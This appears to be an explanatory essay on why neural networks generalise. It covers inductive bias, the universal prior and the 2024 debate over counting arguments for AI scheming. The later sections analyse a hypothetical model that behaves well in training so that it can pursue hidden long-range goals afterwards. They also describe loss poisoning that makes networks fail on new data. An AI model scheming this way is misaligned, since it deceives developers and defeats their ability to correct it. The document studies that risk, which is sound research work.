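# Formal and heuristic theories of how neural networks generalise

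## Generalisation, inductive bias and kinds of theory

Generalisation is a machine-learning system's ability to give good answers on data that was not used to train it. A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat". Its output depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. To train the network, engineers collect examples of inputs with the right outputs, then run a procedure that gradually adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs on those examples are nearly right. Since the engineers already had the right outputs for these examples, they mainly want the network to work on new inputs.

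Trained neural networks usually generalise to new data. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe that networks generalise better than classical learning theory can guarantee or explain. Researchers disagree about why, and about how to predict what a given network will learn.

### Two errors and the gap between them

The training error is a network's average error on its training examples. The error on new data is its average error on fresh examples from the same source. Write $\ell(w;z)$ for a loss, a score of how badly the network with parameters $w$ does on example $z$. With $n$ training examples the two quantities are

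$$L_S(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(w;z_i),\qquad L(w)=\mathbb{E}_z[\ell(w;z)],$$

and the generalisation gap is $L(w)-L_S(w)$.

Nobody can compute $L(w)$ exactly, because the source never runs out of examples. The usual remedy is to hold some examples back from training and measure the error on those. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows that if a function is fixed before a sample of $n$ examples is drawn, its true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/2n}$ with probability at most $\delta$. With 10,000 held-out examples and $\delta$ at 5 per cent, this margin is 1.2 percentage points. The argument does not apply to the training error, because training picked the function to fit those same examples. Much of learning theory is an attempt to recover some guarantee for functions that depend on the data in this way.

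The same textbook reports a typical case. An Inception network with 1,649,402 parameters trains on the 50,000 labelled pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard collection in ten classes, so it has about 33 parameters per picture. It classifies all the training pictures correctly and 89.05 per cent of new ones, a gap of about eleven points. This run used random cropping of the pictures and a penalty on large parameters, two common precautions against overfitting (a close fit to the training examples that fails elsewhere). With neither precaution, accuracy on new pictures falls only to 85.75 per cent, so most of the success must have some other source.

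A small generalisation gap does not guarantee low error on new data. An untrained network has almost no gap, as *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) points out, but its error on new data can still be very large. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) uses the term "optimisation error" for the amount by which training falls short of the best possible fit to the training examples. Low error on new data requires both the gap and the optimisation error to be small.

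### Many functions fit the same data

Suppose a box has a lamp and three switches, A, B and C, and we know whether the lamp lights for four of the eight switch settings. The table shows these four observations beside three candidate rules, with 1 for on and 0 for off.

| A B C | Lamp, as recorded | "Copy A" | "Go with the majority" | "Look it up, else 0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
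| 0 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | no record | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | no record | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 0 | no record | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | no record | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three rules match the record, so each has a training error of zero, but they disagree about three of the four remaining settings. Thirteen other rules also fit, since each of the four missing entries can take either of two values, which gives $2^4=16$ rules in total. The look-up rule resembles what Isola (2024), in *Lecture 6* of a deep learning course at MIT, calls a filing cabinet, because it stores every training pair and has learned nothing about the remaining settings.

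Predicting the lamp at 1 1 1 requires something that the four recorded rows do not contain. This is called inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method prefer some of the functions that fit its training data over others.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, distinguishes two ways to build in such a bias. A restriction removes functions from consideration, for example by allowing only straight lines. A soft bias leaves every function available but ranks them. Wilson's example is a polynomial with many terms, $f(x)=\sum_j w_j x^j$, and a penalty that grows with the order of the term. If the data lie on a straight line, many settings of the coefficients fit every point, but the straight line has the lowest penalty. If the data follow a curve, the model uses higher-order terms only as needed to fit it.

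Restrictions on what a network can represent cannot be the main reason large networks generalise, because these networks can fit almost anything. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes a test in which all the CIFAR-10 labels are replaced with random ones and the same kind of network is trained again. The training loss still goes to zero, but the error on new pictures rises to 90 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. The network can therefore represent a function that memorises random labels, and the training procedure can find it. With the true labels, the same procedure finds a function that works on new pictures.

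The no-free-lunch theorems show that no single bias is best for every purpose. Suppose all sixteen completions of the lamp table count equally. The lamp is on at 1 1 1 in eight of them and off in the other eight, and the same holds for each missing row, so any method's prediction for a missing row is right in half of the completions. Wolpert and Schaffer proved the general version in the 1990s. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states it for yes-or-no classification: averaged over all possible problems, every learning method gets 50 per cent of unseen examples right.

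### Description length and priors

The theorem depends on that equal count, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that the problems people care about are far from evenly distributed. They use description length, the number of bits needed to write something down in a chosen language. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the thing. A tiny program can produce a million repetitions of "01", but almost no strings compress like that, and at most one in 512 strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more. Real data sets, however, can be compressed a good deal. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of tabular and image data sets. For most of the tabular ones, the total was well below the length of a plain listing of the labels, even including the bits for the compressed network itself. For CIFAR-10, they could reject with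 extremely high confidence the hypothesis that the labels were drawn at random.

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so people use substitutes, and the number of parameters is a bad one. Isola asks students to consider $h(x)=10^{-100}f(x)+(1-10^{-100})g(x)$. If $f is an enormous network and $g$ is a tiny one, $h$ has all the parameters of both but behaves like $g$ to any measurable precision.

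A prior is a probability assigned to each hypothesis before the data come in. There are 256 possible rules for the lamp. If each starts with probability 1/256, the sixteen that fit the four observations remain equally probable, which is the no-free-lunch result again. The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, instead favours rules with short descriptions. It comes from running random bits as a program on a universal computer (one that can run any program), and it roughly halves a rule's probability for every extra bit in its description. If "copy A" is four bits shorter than "go with the majority", it starts out about sixteen times as probable. Both rules fit the observations, so this ratio stays the same after the data come in.

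### How training reaches one function

A network holds no list of rules with weights beside them. Training works on the parameters, by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or one of its variants. The lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025) describe the cycle: take a subset of the training examples, compute the gradient of the loss on them (the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest), and move the parameters a small step the opposite way,

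$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w),$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Then repeat with another subset. Cruder than the alternatives, perhaps, but with tens of billions of parameters the methods that need second derivatives are out of reach.

That formula has no term for simplicity or for functions. The link is the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of the parameters to the function the network computes. Many settings can give the same function. Hence, as Wilson notes, a prior over parameters induces a prior over functions. If the parameters are drawn at random, some functions will turn up more often than others. The network's design, its random starting point and the route SGD takes from there could all contribute to the inductive bias, but researchers still dispute how much each does.

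### Five kinds of claim

People call many kinds of claims about this bias "theory", or "intuition" if they dislike them. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), separates a mathematical style, in which researchers seek provable guarantees under idealised conditions, from a physical style, in which they accept approximation to stay close to what networks do. This distinction is useful but too coarse, because it leaves out the loose analogies and verbal arguments that debates about AI risk often rely on. It helps to distinguish five kinds of theory.

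1. A theorem about the real system. Wilson presents a bound that applies to a trained network whatever the optimiser, so long as the examples are independent: the error on new data is, with high probability, at most the training error plus a term that grows with the network's compressed size and shrinks with the number of examples.
2. A theorem about a simplified system. Strip the nonlinear steps out of a network, choose the starting point and data suitably, and one can prove that it learns the strongest correlations between input and output first.
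3. A calculation with unproved approximations that someone checks by measurement. Theorists worked out how the learning rate should scale in infinitely wide networks, applied the recipe to finite ones, and found that the best setting for a narrow network stayed nearly the best for a wide one.
4. A formalism borrowed from another field as an analogy. Some writers treat training as though it drew a program from the universal prior, an object from the theory of computation, and infer from this what sort of network to expect.
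5. A verbal argument. "Bigger networks have more room to memorise, so they will do worse on new data" is one. Counting arguments, which infer that training will probably produce a property because more of the possible networks have it, often come in this form too.

The same mathematics can appear under more than one of these headings, so a reader cannot tell from $2^{-K}$ alone how a writer is using it. Wilson's bound also uses the universal prior, but the theorem holds for any prior, and one that bears no resemblance to the network's own bias only makes the bound looser. In the analogy, the prediction depends entirely on the prior and has no other support if networks do not behave like draws from it.

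### Rigour and accuracy

A theory can be rigorous without being accurate, and vice versa. It is rigorous if its conclusions follow from its assumptions, and accurate if those assumptions fit the networks that people actually train.

The theory of infinitely wide networks is more rigorous than accurate. Under one common way of taking the infinite-width limit, a network behaves as if it were linear in its parameters, and theorists can solve its training exactly using the neural tangent kernel, a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. The proofs are sound, but in that limit the network's internal representations barely change during training, whereas ordinary networks build new ones. Simon and colleagues report that the linear theory often overstates how much data a network needs. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) writes in *Position* that the "external validity" of idealised theory "remains unknown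 until tested". In experiments testing the kernel theory, real networks follow the linear prediction early in training, more closely the wider they are, and then depart from it as their representations change.

Scaling laws, by contrast, predict well without a full derivation. They are simple power laws that relate a network's final loss to its size, its data and the computation spent on it. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, counts them among the few frameworks in the field with real predictive power, since they hold across many orders of magnitude and let researchers forecast the result of an expensive run before starting it. Simon and colleagues list deriving their exponents from first principles as an open problem. The verbal argument that bigger networks generalise worse also had no derivation, and it was wrong. Nguyen cites the tendency of larger networks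 to generalise better as one of the facts that contradicted classical intuition.

Having both properties is not always enough, because a bound can be true of a real network and still be too loose to rule anything out.

No current theory is rigorous, accurate and informative enough to settle what training will produce. Is an unreliable formal theory better or worse than no theory when people must predict this anyway?

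Researchers hold four main views on using theory to study generalisation. Some reason with an imperfect formalism, arguing that it exposes logical mistakes that people miss when they reason informally. Others hold that a wrong formalism is worse than none, because the notation makes false assumptions about networks seem credible. Proponents of learning mechanics, including Simon and colleagues, want approximate theories, judged by how well they predict measurements. Others would rather experiment on the networks themselves than rely on any existing theory.

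## The counting arguments that raised the question

The choice between an unreliable theory and no theory became a live dispute in February 2024, during an argument about deceptive AI. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked a common reason for expecting training to produce scheming, where an AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They took the argument from Joe Carlsmith's *The counting argument for scheming* (2023), part of a report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour to gain power. Belrose and Pope objected that the same reasoning, applied to ordinary training, would imply that neural networks never generalise. Alex Turner endorsed their attack the following week in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). Critics replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things.

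### Carlsmith's strict and hazy arguments

Suppose developers reward a model for the gold coins it collects during an episode, the stretch of activity that they score. Models with different goals could score well. One model's goal might be to get gold coins, and another's might be to get the reward itself. A schemer's goal lies beyond the episode, such as controlling a factory in ten years, and it collects coins because a model that scores well is more likely to survive training with its goal intact. Carlsmith sets out the counting argument roughly as follows.

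1. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. It has to want gold coins, or reward, or something that goes very closely with gold coins.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-range goal, since collecting coins now would serve nearly all of them. This assumes that scheming works, and in particular that good behaviour stops training from changing the goal.
3. So there are "more" schemers that score well than non-schemers that do.
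4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith counts only models that already score well, which makes his argument better than the crudest counting argument. The crudest version would also imply that people can't build cars, since most arrangements of car parts are not a car. People can build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. Carlsmith allows for this kind of selection and claims that schemers still outnumber the other models that score well.

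Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not put most weight on it. Its problem is step 4, which seems to assume that SGD is equally likely to pick any of the high-scoring models. Suppose Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, we can infer little from that ratio about where he ate. SGD may likewise favour one class of model over another.

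Training may also be able to overcome a large ratio of schemer-like goals to other goals. Carlsmith imagines a ratio of $2^{100}$ to one, which is about $10^{30}$ to one. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to offset that ratio, and a very large training run may take more than a million steps. Carlsmith made up the $2^{100}$ figure, so the example shows only that a large ratio doesn't necessarily mean training will produce a schemer.

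The version that does move Carlsmith is the "hazy" counting argument, which has two steps:

1. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer and still score well, at least if scheming is a good strategy for long-range goals.
2. So, without some strong further story about why training won't produce a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight.

The number of goals still matters here. A model could also cooperate with training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, but Carlsmith does not give that possibility comparable weight, because so few goals would lead to it. Counting goals does not give a probability, however. Carlsmith calls the argument "unprincipled and informal", and wonders in a footnote whether he finds it persuasive partly because he spends time among people who take scheming seriously.

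### The same argument about overfitting

Belrose and Pope apply the form of the strict argument to overfitting. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on inputs outside its training data. So there are "more" networks that overfit, and other things equal, we should expect SGD to produce one.

Their worked example is the addition of two four-digit numbers. Each number can take 10,000 values, which gives 100,000,000 possible pairs, and the sums run from 0 to 19,998, which gives 19,999 possible answers. A function from pairs to answers picks one of the 19,999 for every pair, so the number of functions is

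$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}\approx 10^{430{,}100{,}828}.$$

Now fix the right answers to 992 training problems. The other 99,999,008 pairs remain free, and the number of functions that fit the training data is

$$19{,}999^{99{,}999{,}008}\approx 10^{430{,}096{,}561}.$$

The training data reduce the number of possible functions by a factor of about $10^{4{,}267}$, which is enormous by ordinary standards but tiny relative to the total. When Belrose and Pope calculated the share of the remaining functions that get more than half of the unseen sums right, their software rounded the answer to zero. A rough value can be calculated by hand, because a function drawn at random from the remaining ones has one chance in 19,999 of being right on each unseen pair, independently of the other pairs. The share is about one in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$.

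Networks trained on this problem do generalise, so the highly confident prediction was wrong. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero et al., 2022) reports an experiment in which performance began to improve more steeply at about 415 training problems, well short of 992.

The calculation assumes, as the no-free-lunch theorem does, that all completions of the table are equally likely. Under that assumption, no method has a better than one in 19,999 chance of getting an unseen sum right. Belrose and Pope conclude that SGD is nothing like drawing uniformly from the functions that fit the training data.

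They add that the argument leads back to the old mistake of expecting larger networks to generalise worse, since a larger network can represent more functions that fail on new data. Wider networks never do worse than narrow ones if engineers adjust the starting parameters and learning rate to the width.

### Bad solutions close to good ones

A defender of counting could say that the bad functions never belonged in the count, because real networks cannot represent them. Belrose and Pope answer with an experiment by Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, who set out to produce networks that fit their training data perfectly and fail on everything else. They "poisoned" the loss with a second term:

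$$L(\theta)=(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[-\log p_\theta(x,y)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{poison}}\big[-\log\big(1-p_\theta(x,y)\big)\big].$$

Here $p_\theta(x,y)$ is the probability that a network with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the correct label $y$ for input $x$, and $\beta$ sets the share of poisoned examples. The first term falls as the network gets the training examples right, and the second falls as it gets a separate set of examples from the same source wrong. Because the two sets share a source, a network that learns to fail on the second set tends to fail on other new inputs too.

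Huang and colleagues tried this on photographs of house numbers, with 531,000 extra pictures available for poisoning. The ordinary and poisoned networks had the same design and starting parameters, and both scored 100 per cent on the training pictures. On new pictures, the ordinary network scored 97.1 per cent and the poisoned one 28.2.

They also looked at where such solutions lie. On a small artificial problem with two classes, they recorded SGD's position after every tenth pass through the data and started the poisoned training from each recorded position. They found a solution near every one of these positions that had almost perfect training accuracy but less than 53 per cent accuracy on new points, where chance accuracy is 50 per cent. SGD itself passed all of these solutions and finished with 98.5 per cent accuracy on new points.

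Belrose and Pope describe the poisoned networks as no better than chance, which fits the artificial problem but not the house numbers, where guessing among ten digits would get about 10 per cent. This hardly affects their point. Networks can represent functions that fit the data and fail elsewhere, and the parameters for such functions are easy to reach from SGD's path, but training reaches them only if someone explicitly rewards that failure.

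Not every kind of model that fits its training data generalises well. Huang and colleagues trained a linear model with 298,369 parameters and a network of similar size on CIFAR-10. Both fitted the training pictures perfectly, but the linear model classified 49 per cent of new pictures correctly and the network 92 per cent. The counting argument for overfitting therefore leaves out something particular to networks.

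### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, the rule of giving equal probability to each possibility when nothing favours one. They think people trust the rule because it works for coins and dice, but this is poor evidence because manufacturers design dice to land evenly. Even for a die, the rule's predictions depend on how one describes the outcomes. Giving the six faces equal probability predicts rolls well, but giving every orientation in space equal probability predicts them badly, because dice almost never come to rest on a corner. If the only outcomes are "it happens" and "it doesn't", the rule gives every event a probability of one half.

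Bertrand's paradox is the standard demonstration, and *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) applies it to this debate. The paradox concerns a chord drawn "at random" in a circle that contains an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The question is how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

- Pick two random points on the circle and join them. Put a corner of the triangle at the first point. The chord is longer than a side if the second point falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
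- Pick a random radius, then a random point along it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer if the point lies in the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
- Pick a random point inside the circle and make it the chord's midpoint. The chord is longer if the midpoint falls within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

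Each method spreads probability evenly over a different quantity, and the question doesn't specify which to use. Choosing one requires knowing how the chord was drawn. For a neural network, this means knowing how training works, which the counting argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

Some philosophers try to save the principle by restricting it. Michael Huemer would apply it only to whatever is most basic in an explanation. If X explains Y, we may assign equal probabilities to the possibilities for X, but we must derive the probabilities of Y from those. This restriction could save the counting argument for scheming but not the one for overfitting. If an AI system has something like a slot that holds its goal, and the goal drives its behaviour, then goals are more basic than behaviours and we may count goals.

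Belrose and Pope reject the idea of a goal slot. They expect training to produce a collection of habits, each triggered by its own circumstances, which people may later sum up as a goal. Carlsmith was unpersuaded, arguing that people book flights to New York because they want to go there, and that a representation of that goal belongs in the explanation of what they do. Belrose later described the argument against goal slots as a fallback, needed only for readers who still accept some form of indifference.

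### Functions, programs and parameter settings

Most of the replies criticised the counting and did not address the philosophy. In the comments on the post, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that Belrose and Pope had got an absurd answer because they counted functions rather than their implementations. A function can have many implementations, and simple functions have more of them.

The lamp box shows how much this matters. Sixteen rules fit its four recorded rows, so if we count functions, "copy A" gets a probability of 1/16, about 6 per cent. Now suppose the box runs a program exactly 12 bits long, in a language with two instructions. The instruction "copy A" takes 4 bits, and the box ignores the other 8. The instruction "look it up" takes 3 bits, then an 8-bit table of answers follows, and the box ignores the last bit.

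Each look-up table then has 2 programs, so the sixteen tables that fit the record have 32 between them. "Copy A" has $2^8=256$ programs of its own, plus the 2 look-up programs that list the same answers. If every program that fits is equally likely, "copy A" has a probability of 258/288, or about 90 per cent. The data and the principle of indifference are unchanged, but the simple rule is now the most probable.

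That answer depends on the language. If "copy A" took all 12 bits to write, it would have 3 of the 33 programs, and its share would fall back to 9 per cent. The universal prior is based on a similar count over programs of any length.

Training a real network means searching over parameter settings, which need not behave like programs in any convenient language. Still, many settings compute the same function, and the number of settings can differ hugely from one function to another. Huang and colleagues, for instance, estimated that the low-loss regions around good solutions to the house-number problem have at least $10^{10{,}000}$ times the volume of those around bad ones.

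The two sides came to agree that counting functions is a mistake. Hubinger said that it is never sound, and that the arguments he likes had always been about programs or parameters. Turner, who had read an early draft of Belrose and Pope's post, thought the draft had identified this mistake more clearly than the published version. Belrose accepted that one can weight parameter settings by the distribution from which engineers draw a network's starting values, but would not call the result a counting argument, because those weights are facts about the network and don't depend on a principle of indifference.

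The change of units weakens the case for scheming too. Step 3 of the strict argument sounds plausible because there are obviously more possible long-range goals than ways of wanting gold coins, but it is not obvious that more parameter settings implement schemers. Belrose's side pointed out that this claim about parameter settings is a substantive one about networks and could easily be false. Hubinger said that nobody understands parameter space well enough to run the count effectively.

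### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith's own answer, which did not depend on the units, was that the hazy argument was meant to express uncertainty about SGD's inductive bias and did not rely on the assumption that all high-scoring models are equally likely. Carlsmith returned to the example of Bob, whose town now has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing else, we should give a substantial probability to Bob having eaten Chinese food. Then we learn that for last week's outing Bob chose one of the town's hundred golf courses over its thousand cinemas. A guess based on numbers would have been wrong about the outing, but Carlsmith thinks this should change our view of where Bob ate only a little.

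By the same reasoning, someone who knew nothing about SGD could reasonably have given overfitting a high probability, though that guess turned out to be wrong. Carlsmith also asked what the critics would use instead of indifference. If one of a town's thousand residents is a murderer and we have no other evidence, most of us would give any particular resident about a one in a thousand chance of being the murderer, even though nobody set up the town to make each resident equally likely.

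Belrose and Pope had already argued that their criticism covers the hazy version of the counting argument. A similar hazy argument can be made for overfitting. There seem to be many ways to overfit and still do well in training, so the possibility deserves substantial weight. Many researchers found this argument appealing for years, but the evidence went against it.

I would not say this history refutes the hazy argument.

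The overfitting case gives a reason to trust such hunches less, but scheming differs from overfitting. A network that overfits fails on new examples from the same source, whereas a schemer would do well on them because good answers are part of its strategy. Success on new examples therefore can't distinguish a schemer from an honest model. Carlsmith said that to turn this success into evidence against scheming, the critics would have to name a property that SGD favours and that networks that generalise have but schemers lack. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but people disagree about whether schemers lack it.

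In a later comment on the post, Zack Davis gave an example that involves goals directly. Researchers trained a system to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of a video-game level, and it learned to go right instead. When they placed the coin randomly in only a couple of per cent of the training episodes, the system learned to go for the coin. A vast number of strange goals also fitted those episodes, and by a plain count, the system was more likely to learn one of them. Steven Byrnes replied that such a system is far too simple to scheme. A capable schemer could give the right answers in training whatever its goal, so extra training examples would not narrow down its goals in the same way.

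### A wrong count or a wrong kind of argument

Two years later, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* allowed, unlike Belrose and Pope, that counts give some evidence, but argued that this evidence is weaker the further the counting is from how training works. A commenter objected that friendly goals would occupy a tiny share of almost any space, including the space of all parameter settings of a gigantic network. The author replied that only a vanishingly small fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs readily. We can conclude little from a tiny share of the space until we know how strongly the selection process favours it, and nobody knows this for friendly AI.

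Hubinger took the overfitting example to show what goes wrong when people reason about simplicity without a formalism. If Belrose and Pope had counted programs, Hubinger argued, they would have noticed that simple rules have many implementations and would not have reached the absurd conclusion. Belrose replied that their count over functions was already well defined, and that they had used it to show that this style of argument fails. Counting programs instead corrects the prediction about overfitting, but Belrose thought this gave no reason to believe what the new count implies about scheming, because networks are not programs of varying length.

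Hubinger wanted to replace the universal prior with the prior closest to deep learning that still allows theoretical reasoning. Belrose pointed out that theorists already have one, which describes the functions that very wide networks compute when their parameters are random. Hubinger agreed that this was the right sort of basis for a counting argument, but added that it is very hard to draw conclusions about anything like deception from such low-level properties. Belrose had never seen such an argument and challenged Hubinger to produce one.

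## The case for reasoning with an imperfect formalism

Hubinger disagreed with Belrose and Pope about method as well as about scheming. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger conceded that applying theories of inductive bias to real machine-learning systems is "quite fraught", but added that it is "even more fraught if you drop the math!" Hubinger used the universal prior to show Belrose and Pope's mistake about overfitting, and said it was not the real reason to expect deceptive AI.

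Hubinger had defended using models that are probably wrong before this dispute. Suppose we ask whether a future AI system will plan by explicitly searching through possible actions or by doing something stranger. "Something stranger" is more likely to be right because it covers everything except explicit search, but for the same reason we can predict almost nothing from it. With a specific model of search, we can work out what the system would do, and the answer may be roughly right even if the model is literally false. When critics object that real systems probably won't run explicit searches, Hubinger tends to agree and ask them for a better model.

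### Random bits on a tape

The universal prior starts with a universal computer that reads its program from a tape, one bit at a time. A fair coin toss decides each bit. The computer reads until it has a complete program, then runs it. No complete program can be the beginning of a longer one, since the computer would have stopped reading at the end of the shorter program.

1. Take a program of $k$ bits. The computer runs it if the first $k$ tosses all match, which has probability $2^{-k}$. A 3-bit program has a probability of 1/8 and an 8-bit program 1/256.
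2. Many programs compute the same function. Only one of them can be at the start of any given tape, so we can add their probabilities. Writing $|p|$ for the length of program $p$, the weight of a function $f$ is
$$P(f)=\sum_{p\ \text{computes}\ f}2^{-|p|}.$$
3. The shortest program contributes the largest term, $2^{-K(f)}$, where $K(f)$ is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. The whole sum is within a constant factor of that term, and the constant depends on the computer but not on the function.
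4. Some programs never finish, so the weights of all the functions add up to less than 1. Dividing each weight by the total gives the universal prior. Nobody can compute it exactly, because no general method can tell which programs finish.

Belrose objected that no probability distribution gives every infinite string of bits the same probability, and that a preference for short programs is a substantive assumption. Hubinger replied that the derivation assumes only that each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the preference for short programs follows from this.

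Hubinger is right about the derivation. We can't spread probability equally over all finite programs, because there are infinitely many of them and they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If they all had the same positive probability, the total would be infinite, and if they all had probability zero, the total would be zero. Coin tosses avoid the problem by giving equal probability to all opening sequences of bits of the same length. But Belrose is right that this is an assumption. Treating 0 and 1 as equally likely is a choice, like the choice of how to draw the chord in Bertrand's paradox, and nothing about neural networks forces it.

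### Three missing rows

Suppose we return to the lamp box, turn on switch A alone, and see the lamp light. We now have five of the eight rows. Of the 256 possible rules, eight still fit, one for each way of filling in the three missing rows. "Go with the majority" is no longer among them, but "copy A" is. Suppose "copy A" is how the box really works. If the eight rules have equal weights, the true rule has a probability of 1/8.

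Now suppose the shortest program for "copy A" has 3 bits, and the shortest program for each of the other seven rules has 8. Ignoring longer programs, the probability of "copy A" is

$$\frac{2^{-3}}{2^{-3}+7\cdot 2^{-8}}=\frac{32}{39}\approx 0.82.$$

The answer changed only because of the program lengths, which I made up. Other lengths give other answers:

| Bits for "copy A" | Bits for each of the other seven | Probability of "copy A" |
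|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.004 |

The example is therefore circular. We would expect the lamp to copy A because we picked a language in which "copy A" is short. Belrose and Pope had made this point about simplicity in general, arguing that a short description makes a hypothesis more probable only if the language gives short descriptions to probable hypotheses, in which case "simple" just means "likely".

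Hubinger acknowledged that the language is a choice. The aim is to pick the universal computer whose prior best matches machine learning, given that we know machine learning generalises well. But if we pick the language because networks generalise, we can't also use their generalisation as evidence for the resulting prior.

### What memorising costs

The choice of language matters less in bigger problems. A program written in one universal language can be run in another by adding a translator, so switching languages changes the length of a function's shortest program by at most the length of a translator. A translator would be far longer than any of the programs for the lamp box, but it may be too short to matter for a problem with a lot of data.

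Hubinger's reply to the overfitting argument compares two programs. One takes $n$ bits and stops. The other needs $2n$ bits for its core logic and $m$ more to settle what it does on unseen inputs. Of all the tape openings of length $2n+m$, $2^{n+m}$ begin with the short program, since the bits after it can take any value without affecting what it does. Only $2^m$ begin with the long program's core. The short program is therefore $2^n$ times as common, however large $m$ is. Counting only the ways of filling in the $m$ bits would seem to favour the long program by $2^m$ to one, but that count leaves out the unused bits after the short program.

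We can apply this to Belrose and Pope's example of adding four-digit numbers. A table of all 100,000,000 sums takes about 179 megabytes, but only 992 entries have to be correct to fit the training data, and the rest can take any value. Each entry takes about 14.3 bits, so a memorising program needs about 14,170 specific bits, plus the instruction to look up the answer. The combined weight of all such programs is therefore roughly $2^{-14{,}170}$.

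If a program for addition takes 500 bits, its weight is $2^{-500}$, which is more than $2^{13{,}000}$ times the combined weight of all the tables. The tables would outweigh the program only in a language where addition takes more than about 14,000 bits, or nearly two kilobytes. Someone could design such a language on purpose, but in ordinary programming languages addition takes one line.

So the formalism does more than assume its conclusion here. It explains why a learner that picked programs by coin toss would generalise from 992 sums, in almost any reasonable programming language. To explain why a neural network would too, we also need some reason to think that SGD resembles the coin tosses.

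A rough comparison suggests that the resemblance is loose. With a 500-bit program for addition, the universal prior should favour addition over the tables after about 35 training problems. The network in the experiment that Belrose and Pope cited began to improve more steeply at about 415 problems. This is weak evidence, because my 500 bits is a guess and the start of a steep improvement isn't quite the same as a switch to addition. Still, addition may be much less simple for that network than for a programmer.

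### A check on the inference

Hubinger compared using a formalism to running an argument through a proof-checker, a program that rejects any step of a proof that doesn't follow from earlier ones. The assumptions could still be wrong, but the formalism "does check that your argument is sound". Logicians would call such an argument "valid", meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises. A sound argument must also have true premises, and a proof-checker can't test a premise such as the claim that networks resemble random programs.

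Checking validity is still useful, as another argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* shows. Some people argue that schemers are simpler than other models because a schemer can have a very simple goal. Belrose and Pope parodied this by arguing that overfitting is simpler than generalising, and that SGD will therefore favour it, because an overfitting network can do something very simple outside its training data, such as always answering zero. They thought the parody was about as plausible as the original.

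Writing out the whole program shows that the parody counts only the simple part of the function. A network that adds correctly on 992 training problems and answers zero elsewhere has to tell those problems apart from the other 99,999,008. If the experimenters picked the 992 at random, listing them takes about 17,900 bits, and the network still has to produce their answers. The original argument could have a similar flaw, because a schemer needs extra reasoning to work out how to behave in training. Carlsmith thinks this extra reasoning matters more than the saving from a simpler goal.

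Hubinger also gave a formal version of the counting argument for deception. It assumes that an aligned model and a deceptive one have the same knowledge of the world and the same search procedure, and differ only in their objective. The simplest aligned objective takes $a$ bits to specify. A deceptive model needs $l$ bits to specify that it has a long-term objective, and $b$ more to specify which one.

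Suppose $a=20$, $l=12$ and $b=15$. Any particular deceptive objective takes $l+b=27$ bits, so it is 1/128 as likely as the aligned one. But a deceptive model can have any long-term objective, so only the first 12 bits have to be right. Together the deceptive objectives have a weight of $2^{-12}$, 256 times that of the aligned one.

Counting only the bits that have to be right defeats the overfitting argument, but it also supports the argument for scheming. Memorising programs have to get more than 14,000 bits right, while a deceptive objective in this example has to get 12 right. Someone who counts this way can consistently expect networks both to generalise and to scheme, so the failure of the overfitting argument doesn't refute this version of the scheming argument. I think this is Hubinger's best point against Belrose and Pope. Hubinger even said that the absence of overfitting is the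 reason to expect deception, because deception is a simple strategy that accounts for a lot of data.

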